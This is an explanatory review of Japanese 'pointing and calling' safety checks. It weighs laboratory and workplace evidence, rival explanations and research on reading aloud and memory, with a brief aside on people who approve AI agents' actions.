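# Why saying and gesturing might improve attention, and whether the effect lasts

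## What are saying-and-gesturing checks, and what would it mean for them to improve attention?

Pointing and calling is a method of preventing mistakes at work. Before acting, the worker looks at the relevant object, points at it and says its name or state aloud. Railway workers in Japan, where it is called *shisa kanko*, developed the method in the early twentieth century. Japanese factories, construction sites and energy companies later adopted it, as did some railways abroad. In laboratory tests, people who pointed and called made fewer errors than people who did neither, but psychologists have not settled why. Pointing may direct the eyes, speaking may help people remember the words, and both may make people more alert. The method also forces a pause and sometimes requires the worker to recall something before acting, either of which may help. The explanation affects which parts of the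 method a workplace can drop and whether the benefit would last through hundreds of repetitions.

### One check, from the glance to the action

Japanese train drivers check their speed by pointing at the speedometer and calling "speed check, 80", rather than just glancing at the dial (Flight Safety Australia, 2018). The driver looks at the speedometer, stretches out an arm and points her index finger at it, then reads the figure aloud, so that she also hears it. She touches the controls, or decides to leave them alone, only after these steps. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) gives the same order for any meter, lamp or button, with the physical operation always last.

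Versions of the method differ. In guidance for care facilities, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches a more elaborate form. The worker points at the object while saying what it is, then raises the right hand to the ear while considering whether everything really is in order. If it is, the worker brings the hand down towards the object with a loud "*yoshi!*" ("OK!"). Where a raised voice would disturb residents, the ministry suggests checking silently by touch. The Japan Times' *JR gestures* (2008) describes a valve check in which the worker looks at the valve without pointing while calling "Valve open!", then points when saying "OK!". A finding about one version may not hold for the others, since some include a pause to reconsider and some involve no speech.

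The timing of the checks also varies. Takahashi and Haga, in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* (a study of pointing and calling and memory), discuss an observation by Tsukada and colleagues that industrial plant workers may point and call when they read the written instruction for a job, when they see the equipment, or after they have operated it. Tsukada and colleagues objected that existing experiments did not cover the check on the written instruction. In that check, the worker points at words that she may forget or misremember by the time she reaches the machine.

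### How the practice grew

Japanese train crews called out signals before they began pointing at them. According to one story, which The Japan Times treats with caution, the practice began when a steam-engine driver named Yasoichi Hori, fearing that he was losing his sight, called out each signal to his fireman, who called it back. By 1913 a railway manual prescribed this call and response. Pointing was added in the second half of the 1920s. Nishiue, in *Pointing and Calling*, a history by a former train conductor, dates the formal rule to 1970, when Japanese National Railways first required employees to point when calling signals. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association has taught the method to other industries since the 1980s. New York's subway adopted a version in 1996, after conductors had opened doors while part of the train was still in the tunnel. Conductors there must now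 point at a striped board on the platform before opening the doors. The board is opposite the conductor's window only when the whole train is alongside the platform. Toronto's subway guards point at a green triangle, a practice adopted after doors had opened on the wrong side. Whatever such a gesture does for the conductor's attention, it is also useful because a supervisor can see whether the conductor made it.

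### Slips, and errors that a check may not touch

The errors that pointing and calling most plausibly prevents are slips. A slip is an error in which the intention was right and the action was not: a person means to lock the back door, walks past it and goes to bed. Nishiue recounts one of his own. Soon after he began working alone as a conductor, he gave the departure signal a minute early, having skipped the call of the departure time. He knew the rule and meant to follow it. The driver noticed and held the train. (The anecdote cannot show that the call would have caught the error, though it is easy to see how it might have.)

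Slips are typical of familiar work. Shinohara and colleagues explain this with Norman and Shallice's model, in which two systems control behaviour. In familiar situations, what a person perceives triggers a stored routine, or schema, which runs more or less by itself. When something is new or unusual, a supervisory system intervenes and selects the routine deliberately. A slip happens when the wrong routine runs, or the right one fails to start, and the supervisory system does not intervene. Shigemori, Inoue and Sawa (2006), in *Tasks for Estimating Human Error Tendency*, use a similar idea to sort serious railway errors into six types, which combine two failures of attention (distraction, and having too much to attend to) with failures to activate the right procedure. Shinohara and colleagues suggest that saying the state of a thing aloud gives the supervisory system another opportunity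 to intervene.

In an error of judgement, by contrast, the person does what she intended, but the intention was wrong. Suppose a conductor has learned last month's timetable. She looks at the clock, points, correctly calls the time and sends the train off early. She did every step of the check correctly, but she could not learn from looking, pointing and calling that the timetable was out of date. The ministry's pause to wonder whether all is really well might prompt her to doubt it.

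### Four meanings of "better attention"

People who recommend the method usually say that it improves attention or concentration. That can mean at least four things: that the person looks at the object, takes in its state, remembers it, or changes what they do because of it. Two Japanese studies suggest that these do not always happen together.

In *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (2007), the psychologist Shigeru Haga tested how pointing affects gaze. Twenty students watched a row of seven frames on a screen. A triangle or square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of the side frames, then another shape appeared in the centre, and the students clicked a mouse if the two matched. Half of them pointed at every shape, and nobody was allowed to speak. The pointers looked at the side frame on 95.7% of trials, against 75.2% for the others, and looked at it for longer. Yet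 the two groups were about equally accurate, at 97% and 98%. On the last trial, the side shape was a triangle with a gap at its tip. Haga had expected the pointers to notice the gap more often, but only three of the ten did, against two of the ten who did not point.

The equal accuracy is unsurprising, because Haga deliberately made the task easy enough to do without looking closely. One trial with ten people per group is far too little to rule out a real benefit, but seven of the ten people who pointed missed an odd detail in a task where they nearly always looked in the right place.

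Pointing and calling can also improve what people do without improving what they remember. Kajita (2017), in *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, a bachelor's thesis on pointing and calling under time pressure, had participants check items against each other. Those who pointed and called made fewer errors but did not remember the material better. Kajita warned that the task included some searching, which pointing may have made easier, so the result may not be due to better checking alone. It is still plausible, because a driver who reads 80 and brakes has no need to remember the figure an hour later. A driver could also call "signal red", remember having said it, and release the brake anyway. Only a change in the action prevents an accident, so a study that measures only gaze or memory measures something that may lead to that change, not the change itself.

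### The rival explanations

Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*, ran the experiment from which much of the later discussion starts. As Shinohara and colleagues report it, the 1996 team credited the method's success to four things:

- confirmed visual contact with the target;
- attention that stays on the target, together with better memory from recalling and saying it;
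- the use of several senses at once;
- greater activation from moving the muscles.

By 2007 Haga had dropped memory from his list, which now consisted of directing attention, confirming through several channels, raising the brain's arousal, and a new function, preventing hasty reactions. He added that only the last had any data behind it and that nobody had tested the other three. His eye-movement study was a first attempt to provide some of the missing evidence. In *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) later tested five proposed functions in five experiments, including whether pointing draws the gaze and whether the checks strengthen memory.

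If pointing works by directing attention, it should help even without speech, and it should help most when the object is off to one side or surrounded by similar ones. It should help little with a single warning box in the middle of a screen. Haga also supposed that pointing lifts a person from an ordinary relaxed state, which Japanese safety writers call phase II of consciousness, to the sharper phase III. Nakajo, in *Human Reliability Engineering*, accepts that people err least in phase III but points out that it lasts only a short time before they relax again or become tense. So pointing would have to produce this lift at the right moment, and again at each check.

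The idea of several channels is that people may hear a mistake they missed by eye. For example, a driver who misreads a dial may notice that the number sounds odd when she says it. If the method works this way, pointing and calling together should beat either one alone. However, the channels are not independent. People say what they think they saw, so if a misreading sounds normal, they won't catch it by eye or by ear.

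Arousal means a person's general level of alertness, whatever they are attending to. If it explains the benefit, the content of the call should hardly matter. Waving at the ceiling and saying "apple" should work nearly as well, and the effect should be largest in people who are tired or bored. If the benefit comes from the pause, an enforced silence of the same length should work as well as pointing and calling. In 2007 Haga wrote that the reaction times from the 1996 experiment gave the pause hypothesis some support. But in *How can psychology contribute to safety?*, Haga (2017) reported that reaction times in that experiment did not differ significantly between people who pointed, called, did both or did neither. It is hard to see how a pause could explain the fall in errors if it had no clear effect on reaction times.

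Two well-known findings support the idea that saying and gesturing help by improving memory. The production effect is that people remember words they have said aloud better than words they have read silently. The enactment effect is that people remember instructions they have acted out better than instructions they have only read or heard. Shinohara and colleagues describe a related experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, in which pointing and calling while performing each instructed action helped participants remember more. If the checks work by improving memory, their benefit should grow with the delay between check and action. A plant worker who reads an instruction and then walks to the machine should benefit a lot, while a driver who acts at once should benefit hardly at all.

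Retrieval, as distinct from later memory, means bringing information back from memory rather than reading it off what is in view. Shinohara and colleagues asked 20 people to judge pairs of digits by one of three rules, with a cue before each pair showing which rule applied. When the rule could change from one trial to the next, participants responded faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it. They concluded that the method helps people retrieve and activate the right rule, and that it is especially useful where a signal requires a choice among memorised alternatives. Participants did not become more accurate, so the result is only indirect evidence about errors. It still suggests a useful distinction between reading and retrieving. A driver who says "speed check, 80" is reading a dial, while one who must also say what the limit is on that stretch of track has to retrieve something.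 If the benefit comes from retrieval, only the call that includes the limit should help much.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and repetition may affect the mechanisms they describe differently. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition. For example, a worker's own voice may at first make her more alert but later stop doing so. Automatization is the process by which a practised action comes to need little attention, so that a worker can raise her arm and say "OK" before her eyes have settled on what she is checking. During long stretches of monitoring, workers may also become worse at detecting rare signals as the task goes on (the vigilance decrement) or think about something else while still carrying out the task (mind wandering).

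### The approver

People who supervise AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Some agents stop before certain actions and wait for a person, here called the approver, to accept or refuse. There are many requests and nearly all are fine, so accepting soon becomes a habit. If an approver accepts a deletion out of habit, but would have refused it had she taken it in, she has made a slip. If she understands the deletion but wrongly thinks it harmless, she has made an error of judgement. A designer could adapt the railways' method by requiring her to restate the action before she decides. She could do this verbatim, by repeating or copying the words while they are in view, or from memory, by describing the action in her own words with the text hidden. Both take time and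 involve producing words, but only restatement from memory requires her to retrieve anything. Either would also add to her workload. Shinohara and colleagues note that Japanese workers who must point and call at a great many signals can become tired and hurried, and may make errors as a result.

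## How strong is the evidence that pointing and calling prevents errors?

Most of the evidence comes from a few Japanese laboratory experiments in which people pressed buttons in response to simple signals. Participants who pointed and called pressed far fewer wrong buttons than those who did neither. Evidence from workplaces is much weaker, although writers often present the laboratory result as a finding from railways.

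### The button-pressing experiments

Kiyomiya, Ikeda and Tomita published the earliest known experiment on the method in 1965. As Shinohara and colleagues describe it, participants did a choice reaction task, in which five visual signals appeared in random order and the correct response depended on the signal. Before responding, participants pointed at the signal, called out what it showed, did both or did neither, depending on the condition. They made significantly fewer errors when they did both.

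Haga and colleagues based the first of their two 1996 experiments on this design, and they also found that pointing and calling reduced errors. In the second, they studied responses triggered by the wrong signal, much as a train driver might start her train after seeing a green light meant for the neighbouring track. Pointing and calling significantly reduced these errors too. This result is perhaps more relevant to accidents, because the error closely resembles a slip.

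The best-known figures come from a 1994 test by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. They are probably from the first of Haga's experiments, which compared the same four conditions, though the safety literature usually credits only the institute. Many retellings give only the highest and lowest error rates. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare publishes all four, and its chart shows that the errors were wrong button presses.

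| What participants did before pressing | Wrong presses per 100 | Share of the "neither" rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.38 | 100% |
| Called only | 1.00 | 42% |
| Pointed only | 0.75 | 32% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38 | 16% |

The full check therefore cut errors by 84%, or by two wrong presses in every hundred. It is less clear who the participants were. The Japan Times and IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, call them workers, while Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* calls them volunteers. None of the three reports how many people took part or how many presses they made. Those numbers matter because the error rates are so low. In 1,000 presses, a rate of 0.38% is about four errors, so one or two lucky guesses would noticeably change the result.

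### Do the two parts do more together?

Pointing and calling together produced the lowest error rate, but this does not show that each makes the other more effective. Two unrelated precautions would also prevent more errors together than either alone.

One way to check is to think of each part as a filter. Calling alone let through 42% of the errors and pointing alone let through 32%. If the filters worked independently, calling would let through 42% of whatever pointing had missed. That would leave 0.42 × 0.32, or about 13%, of the original errors, which is 0.32 wrong presses per 100. The actual rate was 0.38, slightly worse than this prediction. (Simply adding the two effects gives an impossible answer. Pointing removed 1.63 errors per 100 and calling removed 1.38, which makes 3.01, and there were only 2.38 to remove.)

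These figures provide no evidence that pointing and calling strengthen each other. They do suggest that the two work in somewhat different ways, because adding calling to pointing halved the remaining errors. If both worked only by making people look properly, for example, adding calling should have helped little.

Even this conclusion depends on small differences. By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need about 6,400 presses per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 0.75% and 0.38%, assuming that one press did not affect the next. About 530 would be enough to detect the difference between 2.38% and 0.38%. The finding that the full check beats no check is therefore much more reliable than any ranking of its parts. A workplace where people cannot raise their voices might keep most of the benefit by pointing alone, but a single set of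 error rates is weak evidence for that decision.

### How wrong presses became railway accidents

*The neural time course of self-oriented pointing and labeling in visual processing* (Kelly, Vlasak and Tang, 2026) states in its introduction that pointing and calling "has reduced railway accidents by 85%". No experiment described above measured accidents. The number almost certainly comes from the 1994 test, and its meaning seems to have changed in two steps.

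In 2008 an official of the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association showed the research to a reporter from The Japan Times. She wrote that people doing a simple task had made almost 85% fewer mistakes, which is accurate apart from some generous rounding. Then, in 2017, Richarz wrote an article for the website Atlas Obscura, which the blog Isegoria excerpted. He called the method "a system that reduces workplace errors by up to 85 percent". The wrong presses had become workplace errors. The design podcast 99% Invisible repeated his wording and credited it to "studies". Kelly and colleagues cite Richarz among their sources, but they turned the workplace errors into railway accidents and dropped the "up to". (Their own experiment, on how the brain responds to coloured squares, does not depend on the figure.)

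Official advice can also blur the distinction between the test and real work. In a leaflet on preventing accidents at work, the health and labour ministry prints the same four rates and says that pointing and calling cuts mistakes to about a sixth. That was true in the test, but a foreman reading the leaflet could easily assume that it was also true on building sites.

Errors and accidents can fall by very different amounts. Many errors do no harm because somebody catches them, as the driver did when Nishiue gave the departure signal a minute early. Many accidents begin with something that pointing and calling wouldn't prevent, such as a broken rail. If the slips it targets caused 30% of a railway's accidents, and it prevented 84% of those slips, accidents would fall by about 25%.

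It would also be hard to work out the effect on accidents from Japan's history, because the method came in gradually over decades while the railways changed in many other ways. Flight Safety Australia, discussing whether the method works, mentions that Japan has one passenger death per 51.4 billion passenger-kilometres. That impressive record also reflects the track, the trains, the signalling and the automatic systems that stop a train when its driver doesn't.

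### Five experiments on five explanations

The 1965 and 1996 experiments mainly tested whether the method reduces errors. Shigemori and colleagues (2013) investigated why in five experiments. Japan's transport ministry (2010) had already described a matching set of experiments in its safety newsletter, with Shigemori's help. Participants did each task both with and without some part of the check, and the researchers varied which came first so that practice would not favour either.

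In the first experiment, which tested attention, 29 people counted dots scattered over sheets of paper against a time limit. They counted more accurately when they pointed, and the researchers took this as evidence that pointing directs attention to the target. However, pointing can also help people keep track of which dots they have counted. Kelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlson and others in which pointing made counting easier by reducing the load on working memory, the short-term store people use while doing a task. A driver pointing at a single signal has no series of items to keep track of, so she would not get this part of the benefit.

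The researchers tested memory by showing 48 people a series of coloured circles and having them press the button of the matching colour. After ten to twelve circles, participants had to judge whether the latest one matched a circle a certain number of places earlier. Calling out the colours helped them compare the latest circle with the one just before it, but made them worse at comparing it with the one three places back. The ministry concluded that people do better working in their own way when a task is complicated and unfamiliar. Perhaps saying each new colour made the older ones harder to hold in mind. Kelly and colleagues, summarising the 2013 study, mention only that calling improved recall, not that it made people worse at the harder comparison.

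Another proposed function of calling is that people notice their own errors when they hear themselves speak. In a test of this idea, 118 participants saw a circle every second. They had to press a button for the common black circles and hold back for the occasional white ones. They wrongly pressed for fewer white circles when they called out each signal. This fits the idea that hearing the call helps, but calling may also have delayed the press. Having some participants speak while unable to hear themselves would better separate these explanations.

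In one study of arousal, about 20 people monitored a screen for an hour. They had to press a button when a rare target appeared and ignore dummy signals that appeared every minute. The researchers analysed the second half-hour. Compared with doing nothing, participants made fewer errors when they pointed with a slightly bent arm and spoke at a moderate volume, but more when they stretched the arm out fully and called loudly.

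The ministry blamed fatigue, arguing that a large gesture becomes tiring when checks are frequent. That is possible, but one gesture a minute does not sound exhausting. Chance may also have played a part, since targets were rare and there were only about 20 participants. The result still casts some doubt on the usual training, in which the health and labour ministry teaches workers to extend the arm and call out clearly. The transport ministry ended its article by recommending a straight arm and a loud voice in situations where people tend to drift off, which would seem to include an hour of watching for rare signals.

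The last experiment was about hasty responses. Twenty-five people chose the larger of two numbers, sometimes by value and sometimes by print size. If a 19 in small print appeared beside an 18 in large print, the correct answer depended on the rule. People made fewer errors when they pointed. In a separate test, the researchers instead gave people one second to attend to the task before starting, and the error rate was about the same as with pointing. So a short pause may have been all that participants needed in this task.

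The experiments make it plausible that the check helps in more than one way. They do not show how much of the 84% each explanation accounts for, because each used a different task and four of the five tested only pointing or only calling. Some, such as the dot-counting experiment, also failed to isolate the function they were meant to test.

The researchers were also developing software to let railway staff experience the benefits, since workers often neglect the check or perform it mechanically. The transport ministry suggested that this happens because the checks are usually easy and mistakes are rare, so a worker seldom sees the method prevent anything. *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* (Shigemori, Sato and Masuda, 2012) reports that conductors and train drivers were more convinced of the method's effectiveness after trying the software.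 This shows that the software is persuasive, but not that the staff went on to make fewer mistakes.

### New York's wrongly stopped trains

The New York subway adopted pointing and calling in 1996. Within two years, incidents of trains stopping at the wrong place along the platform fell by 57%, according to a Metropolitan Transportation Authority spokeswoman cited in Flight Safety Australia.

The fall is large, and it happened among real workers. But there was no control group of comparable lines or stations where conductors carried on as before, so nobody can tell how many incidents there would have been without the rule. The subway adopted the rule after mistakes with the doors. Managers often act when such mistakes have been unusually frequent, and incidents tend to fall after a bad period even if nobody does anything. The authority may also have trained or supervised its staff more closely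 when it introduced the rule, which could explain some of the fall.

A percentage also doesn't show how many incidents there were. A fall from seven incidents to three is 57%, and so is a fall from 700 to 301, but the first could easily be luck.

More basically, it is unclear what the 57% figure measures. The conductor points at the striped board only after the operator has stopped the train, so pointing could keep her from opening the doors in the tunnel but could hardly make the train stop in the right place. Perhaps the authority counted only the cases in which a conductor opened the doors of a wrongly stopped train. Or perhaps operators took more care once they knew that conductors were checking. Only the first explanation would make the figure a direct measure of the conductors' own errors.

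Later figures would be even harder to interpret, because any fall after 1999 could be due to a new door system. According to 6sqft's *Why Do Subway Conductors Always Point After Pulling Into a Station?*, new trains from 1999 required the operator to enable the doors, on the platform side only, once the train had stopped correctly. This system came too late to explain a fall within two years of 1996. (6sqft dates the pointing rule to 1966, probably by mistake, since Now I Know's *Safety Zebras* reports that the authority gives September 1996.)

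### Whether workers do it at all

Laboratory participants point and call because an experimenter is watching. In the task-switching study by Shinohara and colleagues, participants pointed and called correctly almost every time. People at work may skip the gestures and calls.

For a master's thesis on pointing and calling in the construction industry, Hamaguchi (2021) watched a building site in Osaka from 9.30 in the morning until 3 in the afternoon, with a break for lunch. Workers carried out 70 tasks that required the check, and he never saw anyone do it. One site is weak evidence about construction in general, and a railway with a long tradition of the practice may be very different. But Hamaguchi also found that, although the industry had adopted the method, neither the large contractors nor the industry's safety association had compiled data on whether it had become established.

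The 84% figure describes what happens when people carry out the check, but an employer introducing a rule needs to know what happens when people are told to do so. If workers did the check half the time, and it was just as effective when they did, errors would fall by 42%. The fall would be smaller still if they skipped it mainly when rushed or distracted, when they would be most likely to need it.

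Kajita studied the effect of hurry directly. In her second experiment, she recorded pointing, calling and looking separately. Participants responded faster when pressed for time, and Kajita suggested that they may have shortened each part of the check. A shortened check might still look like pointing and calling to someone watching from across a room.

### Missing studies

A good next step would be for an independent group to repeat the 1996 experiments and publish its plan before collecting any data. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder to choose the best-looking comparison after seeing the results. There appears to be no preregistered test of whether pointing and calling reduces errors. Kelly and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but they measured electrical activity in the brain and had no condition in which participants simply looked. Independence matters because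 Haga was an author of both the 1996 and 2013 studies.

Repeating the experiment would also help because some experiments, including Haga's eye-movement study and the task-switching study, have found no gain in accuracy. Haga's task was easy by design, and only 199 of 7,992 responses in the task-switching study were wrong, which left little room for improvement. These results don't contradict the 84% figure, but they suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task.

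Nobody seems to have measured whether the benefit lasts a full working day, let alone months. The longest session described here lasted an hour. A conductor may make the same call hundreds of times a week for years, and an effect that depends on novelty could disappear before she finishes training. Few studies have included experienced workers. Shigemori and colleagues recruited conductors and drivers, but asked for their opinions of the method instead of counting their errors. Students learning an unfamiliar task make errors for different reasons than veterans do, so the method could be more or less useful to veterans.

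Such studies would have to be large, because skilled people seldom make errors. Suppose a conductor makes a certain error once in 10,000 stops, and the check prevents 84% of those errors. Researchers would need to observe about 130,000 stops with the check and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No laboratory could observe that many stops, but a large subway system could do so quickly. It could introduce the check on some lines before others, in random order, and count the errors on all of them.

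## Does saying something aloud improve attention or only later memory?

Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people are more likely to remember a word later if they have said it aloud, and extra attention does not seem to be the main reason. It is less clear that speaking helps people notice what is in front of them at the time. People can read a story aloud while thinking about something else, although reading aloud seems to help proofreaders find mistakes.

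### The standard experiment

Hopkins and Edwards reported in 1972 that people recognised words better after reading them aloud, but few researchers followed this up. MacLeod, Gopie and colleagues (2010), in *The Production Effect*, named the finding and ran eight experiments on it. In the first, 44 students saw 80 common nouns one at a time, and read the 40 blue words aloud and the 40 white words silently. In the memory test, they saw 20 words of each colour and 20 new ones, and indicated whether each had been on the list. They recognised 76% of the words they had read aloud and 60% of those they had read silently. They also mistook 22% of the new words for words on the list.

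The students remembered the spoken words better despite having less time to look at them, so longer viewing does not explain the benefit. A blue word disappeared once they had said it, whereas a white word stayed on the screen for two seconds.

The advantage appeared only when people were deliberately trying to remember. Before the recognition test, the students read the remaining words as fast as they could. People usually read a word faster if they have seen it recently, so this kind of test can reveal memories they aren't trying to use. Having said a word aloud earlier did not speed up reading any further. This is a reason to doubt that the production effect has much to do with a driver who calls "signal red" and brakes, because she is responding to a signal she can see, not trying to remember whether she saw it.

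### What counts as saying it

To improve later memory, the response has to be specific to the word. When MacLeod and colleagues asked 24 students to say "yes" to each blue word instead of reading it aloud, the students recognised 62.5% of the blue words and 62.5% of the white ones. Another 24 students pressed the space bar for each blue word. They recognised 67% of the blue words and 61% of the white ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and two students accounted for half of it.

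Some versions of pointing and calling end with a general "OK!" or "*yoshi!*". Saying this at every valve should not help a worker remember any of them. Saying "valve open" could help, but less if she says that at every valve too.

Silently mouthing a word can also improve memory for it. Students recognised 78% of the words they had mouthed, against 60% of the words they had only read. Forrin, MacLeod and Ozubko (2012), in *Widening the boundaries of the production effect*, found that spelling, writing and typing words also improved memory. Earlier experiments by Gathercole and Conway suggest that ordinary speech works better than mouthing or writing. Still, a care worker who must not disturb sleeping residents could probably keep some of the memory benefit by mouthing what she is checking.

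Hearing one's own voice may add to the memory benefit. Memory Key's *Reading information aloud to yourself improves memory* describes an experiment by Forrin and MacLeod in which 75 students spent about 15 minutes reading 160 common words into a recorder, without knowing why. Two weeks later, they returned for a session that compared different ways of reading and listening to the words, and they remembered words best after reading them aloud. The University of Waterloo's *Study finds reading information aloud to yourself improves memory* attributes the benefit to the combination of speaking and hearing oneself, while Memory Key puts more weight on the students' own involvement than on the movements of speech. The mouthing result shows that sound is not essential, but it doesn't rule out a further benefit from hearing one's own voice.

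### Why spoken words might stand out

MacLeod and colleagues think that saying a word makes it distinctive. Reading any word leaves some memory of it, and saying it adds a memory of having said it. If a person remembers saying a word when she sees it again in the test, she can infer that it was on the list. For words she read silently, she has to rely on other signs, such as whether the word feels familiar.

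A small example shows how this could produce the students' scores. Suppose that a word from the list feels familiar enough for a person to recognise it 60% of the time. If she said the word aloud, suppose she also remembers saying it in 40% of the cases where familiarity fails. She will then recognise 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.40), or 76%, of the spoken words, and 60% of the silent ones. (The 60% and 40% are simply the values that reproduce the results.)

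Now suppose she reads every word aloud. Speaking no longer distinguishes some words on the list from others, and MacLeod and colleagues argue that she is then unlikely to think of using her memories of speaking during the test. If those memories help her recognise only 10% of the words she would miss by familiarity alone, instead of 40%, she will recognise 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.10), or 64%, of the words. Her advantage over someone who read everything silently falls from 16 percentage points to four, and it disappears if she never thinks of using the memories.

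The weakest part of this explanation is the claim about what she thinks of. She hasn't said any of the test's new words, so having said a word would still be excellent evidence that it was on the list. It is not obvious why she would ignore that evidence just because she had also said every other word on the list.

But the advantage shrinks when one group reads everything aloud and another reads everything silently. MacLeod and colleagues compared such groups with students who read some words each way, using both the yes-or-no test and a test in which students saw two words and chose the one from the list.

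| Test | Who read aloud and silently | Aloud, % correct | Silent, % correct | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The same students | 76.0 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Yes or no | Separate groups | 69.7 | 63.5 | 6.2 |
| Choice of two | The same students | 87.2 | 73.9 | 13.3 |
| Choice of two | Separate groups | 84.3 | 81.1 | 3.2 |

In both tests, the advantage of reading aloud was about ten points smaller when separate groups were compared, and neither of the smaller differences was statistically reliable. In the yes-or-no test, the students who had read everything aloud said yes to old words six points more often, but they also said yes to new words seven points more often. They seem to have been more willing to say yes rather than better at telling old words from new.

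With only 15 students in each group, these experiments could easily have missed a small benefit, and later researchers did find one. *Production improves recognition and reduces intrusions in between-subject designs* (2023), a meta-analysis that pools results from many experiments, confirms that people who read everything aloud recognise more words than people who read everything silently, although the benefit is smaller than when the same people read some words aloud and others silently. People who read everything aloud do not recall more words from memory overall, but they "recall" fewer words that were never on the list.

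Comparisons between separate groups are the better guide to pointing and calling as a routine, because a conductor who must call every departure time resembles someone who reads the whole list aloud. If she called only the unusual times, those might stand out more. Roberts, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension*, cite work by Icht and others suggesting that people remember the words they say aloud better when they say fewer of the words aloud.

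### Stronger memories, or neglected silent words?

Another explanation is that speech strengthens the memory of a word. This would explain why people benefit even when they read everything aloud, but not why they benefit more from reading only some of the words aloud. Roberts and colleagues describe a proposal by Fawcett and Ozubko that combines the two explanations. On this view, speaking always makes a word feel slightly more familiar. When people also read some words silently, they get an additional benefit from remembering that they said the others.

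Attention could play a part if students who expect to read some words aloud put less effort into the rest. The measured advantage of speaking would then be too large, because part of it would come from reading the silent words badly. Bodner, Taikh and Fawcett found some support for this in *Assessing the costs and benefits of production in recognition*. When people read some words aloud and others silently, their memory for the silent words suffered, and there was little sign of an extra benefit for the spoken ones.

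The results of MacLeod and colleagues partly agree. In the choice-of-two test, students who read everything silently recognised 81.1% of the words, while those who read some words aloud recognised only 73.9% of the words they had read silently. This fall of about seven points accounts for most of the difference between the two designs, because spoken words rose by only three points. In the yes-or-no test, spoken words gained more (six points) than silent words lost (four), but those scores also depend on how willing people are to say yes. The comparisons are between small groups of different students, so the exact split is uncertain.

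Students might remember silently read words less well even if they hadn't neglected them. For example, a student might doubt during the test that she had seen a word because she couldn't remember saying it. MacLeod and colleagues tested the neglect explanation more directly by having students make a judgement about the meaning of every word before reading it aloud or silently. If the difference in memory came only from careless reading of the silent words, this should have removed it, but it did not. In another experiment, students worked out each word from its first letter and a clue, such as "the tiny infant commonly put in a cradle", then said either the word or "next". They still remembered the words they had said better than the words they hadn't.

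So speaking helps memory even when people have already had to think about the word. But this does not rule out that speaking also improves attention. In the experiment where students said "yes" to each blue word, they could respond correctly from the colour alone, whereas saying "cradle" would have required them to identify the word. A call could similarly help a worker by making her identify a signal that she might otherwise have only glanced at. To study memory, the later experiments removed this possible benefit by making students process every word, whether or not they said it.

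### Remembering the words without understanding them

Saying something aloud can help people remember it even if it means nothing to them. When MacLeod and colleagues used invented words such as "slass" and "prench", students recognised 71% of those they had read aloud and 52% of those they had read silently. A worker who reads an instruction aloud needs to understand it as well as remember it.

Roberts and colleagues tested memory and understanding separately. In their first experiment, 47 students read ten short passages, five aloud and five silently, and answered five multiple-choice questions after each. Some questions asked for facts stated in the passage. For example, one passage said that children in simple societies learn certain things "because they must survive", and students had to say what those things were needed for. Other questions required an inference or an understanding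 of the whole passage, such as how the author developed the main idea of a paragraph.

The researchers reasoned that if speaking strengthened people's memory of the whole passage, that memory should also help them make inferences, so answers to both kinds of question should improve. If speaking only made the exact words stand out, it should help mainly with questions that closely matched the text. The researchers repeated the experiment twice online, then ran a fourth with new passages and only questions about understanding.

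| Experiment | People | Memory questions, % correct aloud / silent | Comprehension questions, % correct aloud / silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 47 | 81 / 72 | 80 / 74 |
| Second, online | 64 | 81 / 74 | 82 / 81 |
| Third, online | 151 | 85 / 81 | 87 / 85 |
| Fourth, online | 131 | not tested | 54 / 52 |

Reading aloud reliably improved answers to the memory questions. It reliably improved answers to the comprehension questions only in the first experiment, and the evidence there was weak. Roberts and colleagues concluded that reading aloud helps memory but not comprehension, and they think this supports the distinctiveness explanation.

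Comprehension scores were slightly higher after reading aloud in all four experiments. Averaged across all participants, the gain was about two points, compared with almost six points for memory. In the three experiments with both kinds of question, the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the two gains, so a small benefit to understanding remains possible. But they calculated that, in the second and fourth experiments, the comprehension results fitted "no effect" several times better than an effect. In PsyPost's *Reading aloud boosts memory but not understanding*, Roberts named the reliance on this kind of evidence as the major caveat and called for tests with other measures of comprehension.

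Even if reading an instruction aloud has a small benefit, it is a poor way to make sure that somebody understands it. A plant worker who reads out "close valve 12B before opening 12A" may be more likely to remember the numbers when she reaches the valves. But if 12B is stuck, she may not realise that opening 12A first would flood the line.

### Speaking while thinking about something else

Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek (2013), in *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander*, found some evidence that speaking keeps a person's mind on the words. They had 211 students read one passage of popular science aloud, read another silently and listen to a recording of a third. Up to ten times during each passage, a box appeared on the screen and students reported whether their mind had just been wandering. They answered yes 51% of the time when listening and 36%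 when reading silently. The rate was lower still when they read aloud, by about ten points in one group of students and 14 in a second group that repeated the experiment.

Yet reading aloud did not reliably improve students' scores on a true-or-false test about the passage. Students who reported more mind wandering while reading silently tended to remember less, but this relationship did not appear when they read aloud. The researchers note that mind wandering may have been too rare, and memory too good, for them to detect a relationship, but they consider this unlikely.

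Varao Sousa and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Franklin and others that found the opposite. People's minds wandered 32% of the time when they read aloud and 21% when they read silently. Participants had to press a key to see each new sentence of the story, which may have interrupted the rhythm of their speech and let their thoughts drift. They also read the whole story either aloud or silently, whereas the students of Varao Sousa and colleagues read passages both ways.

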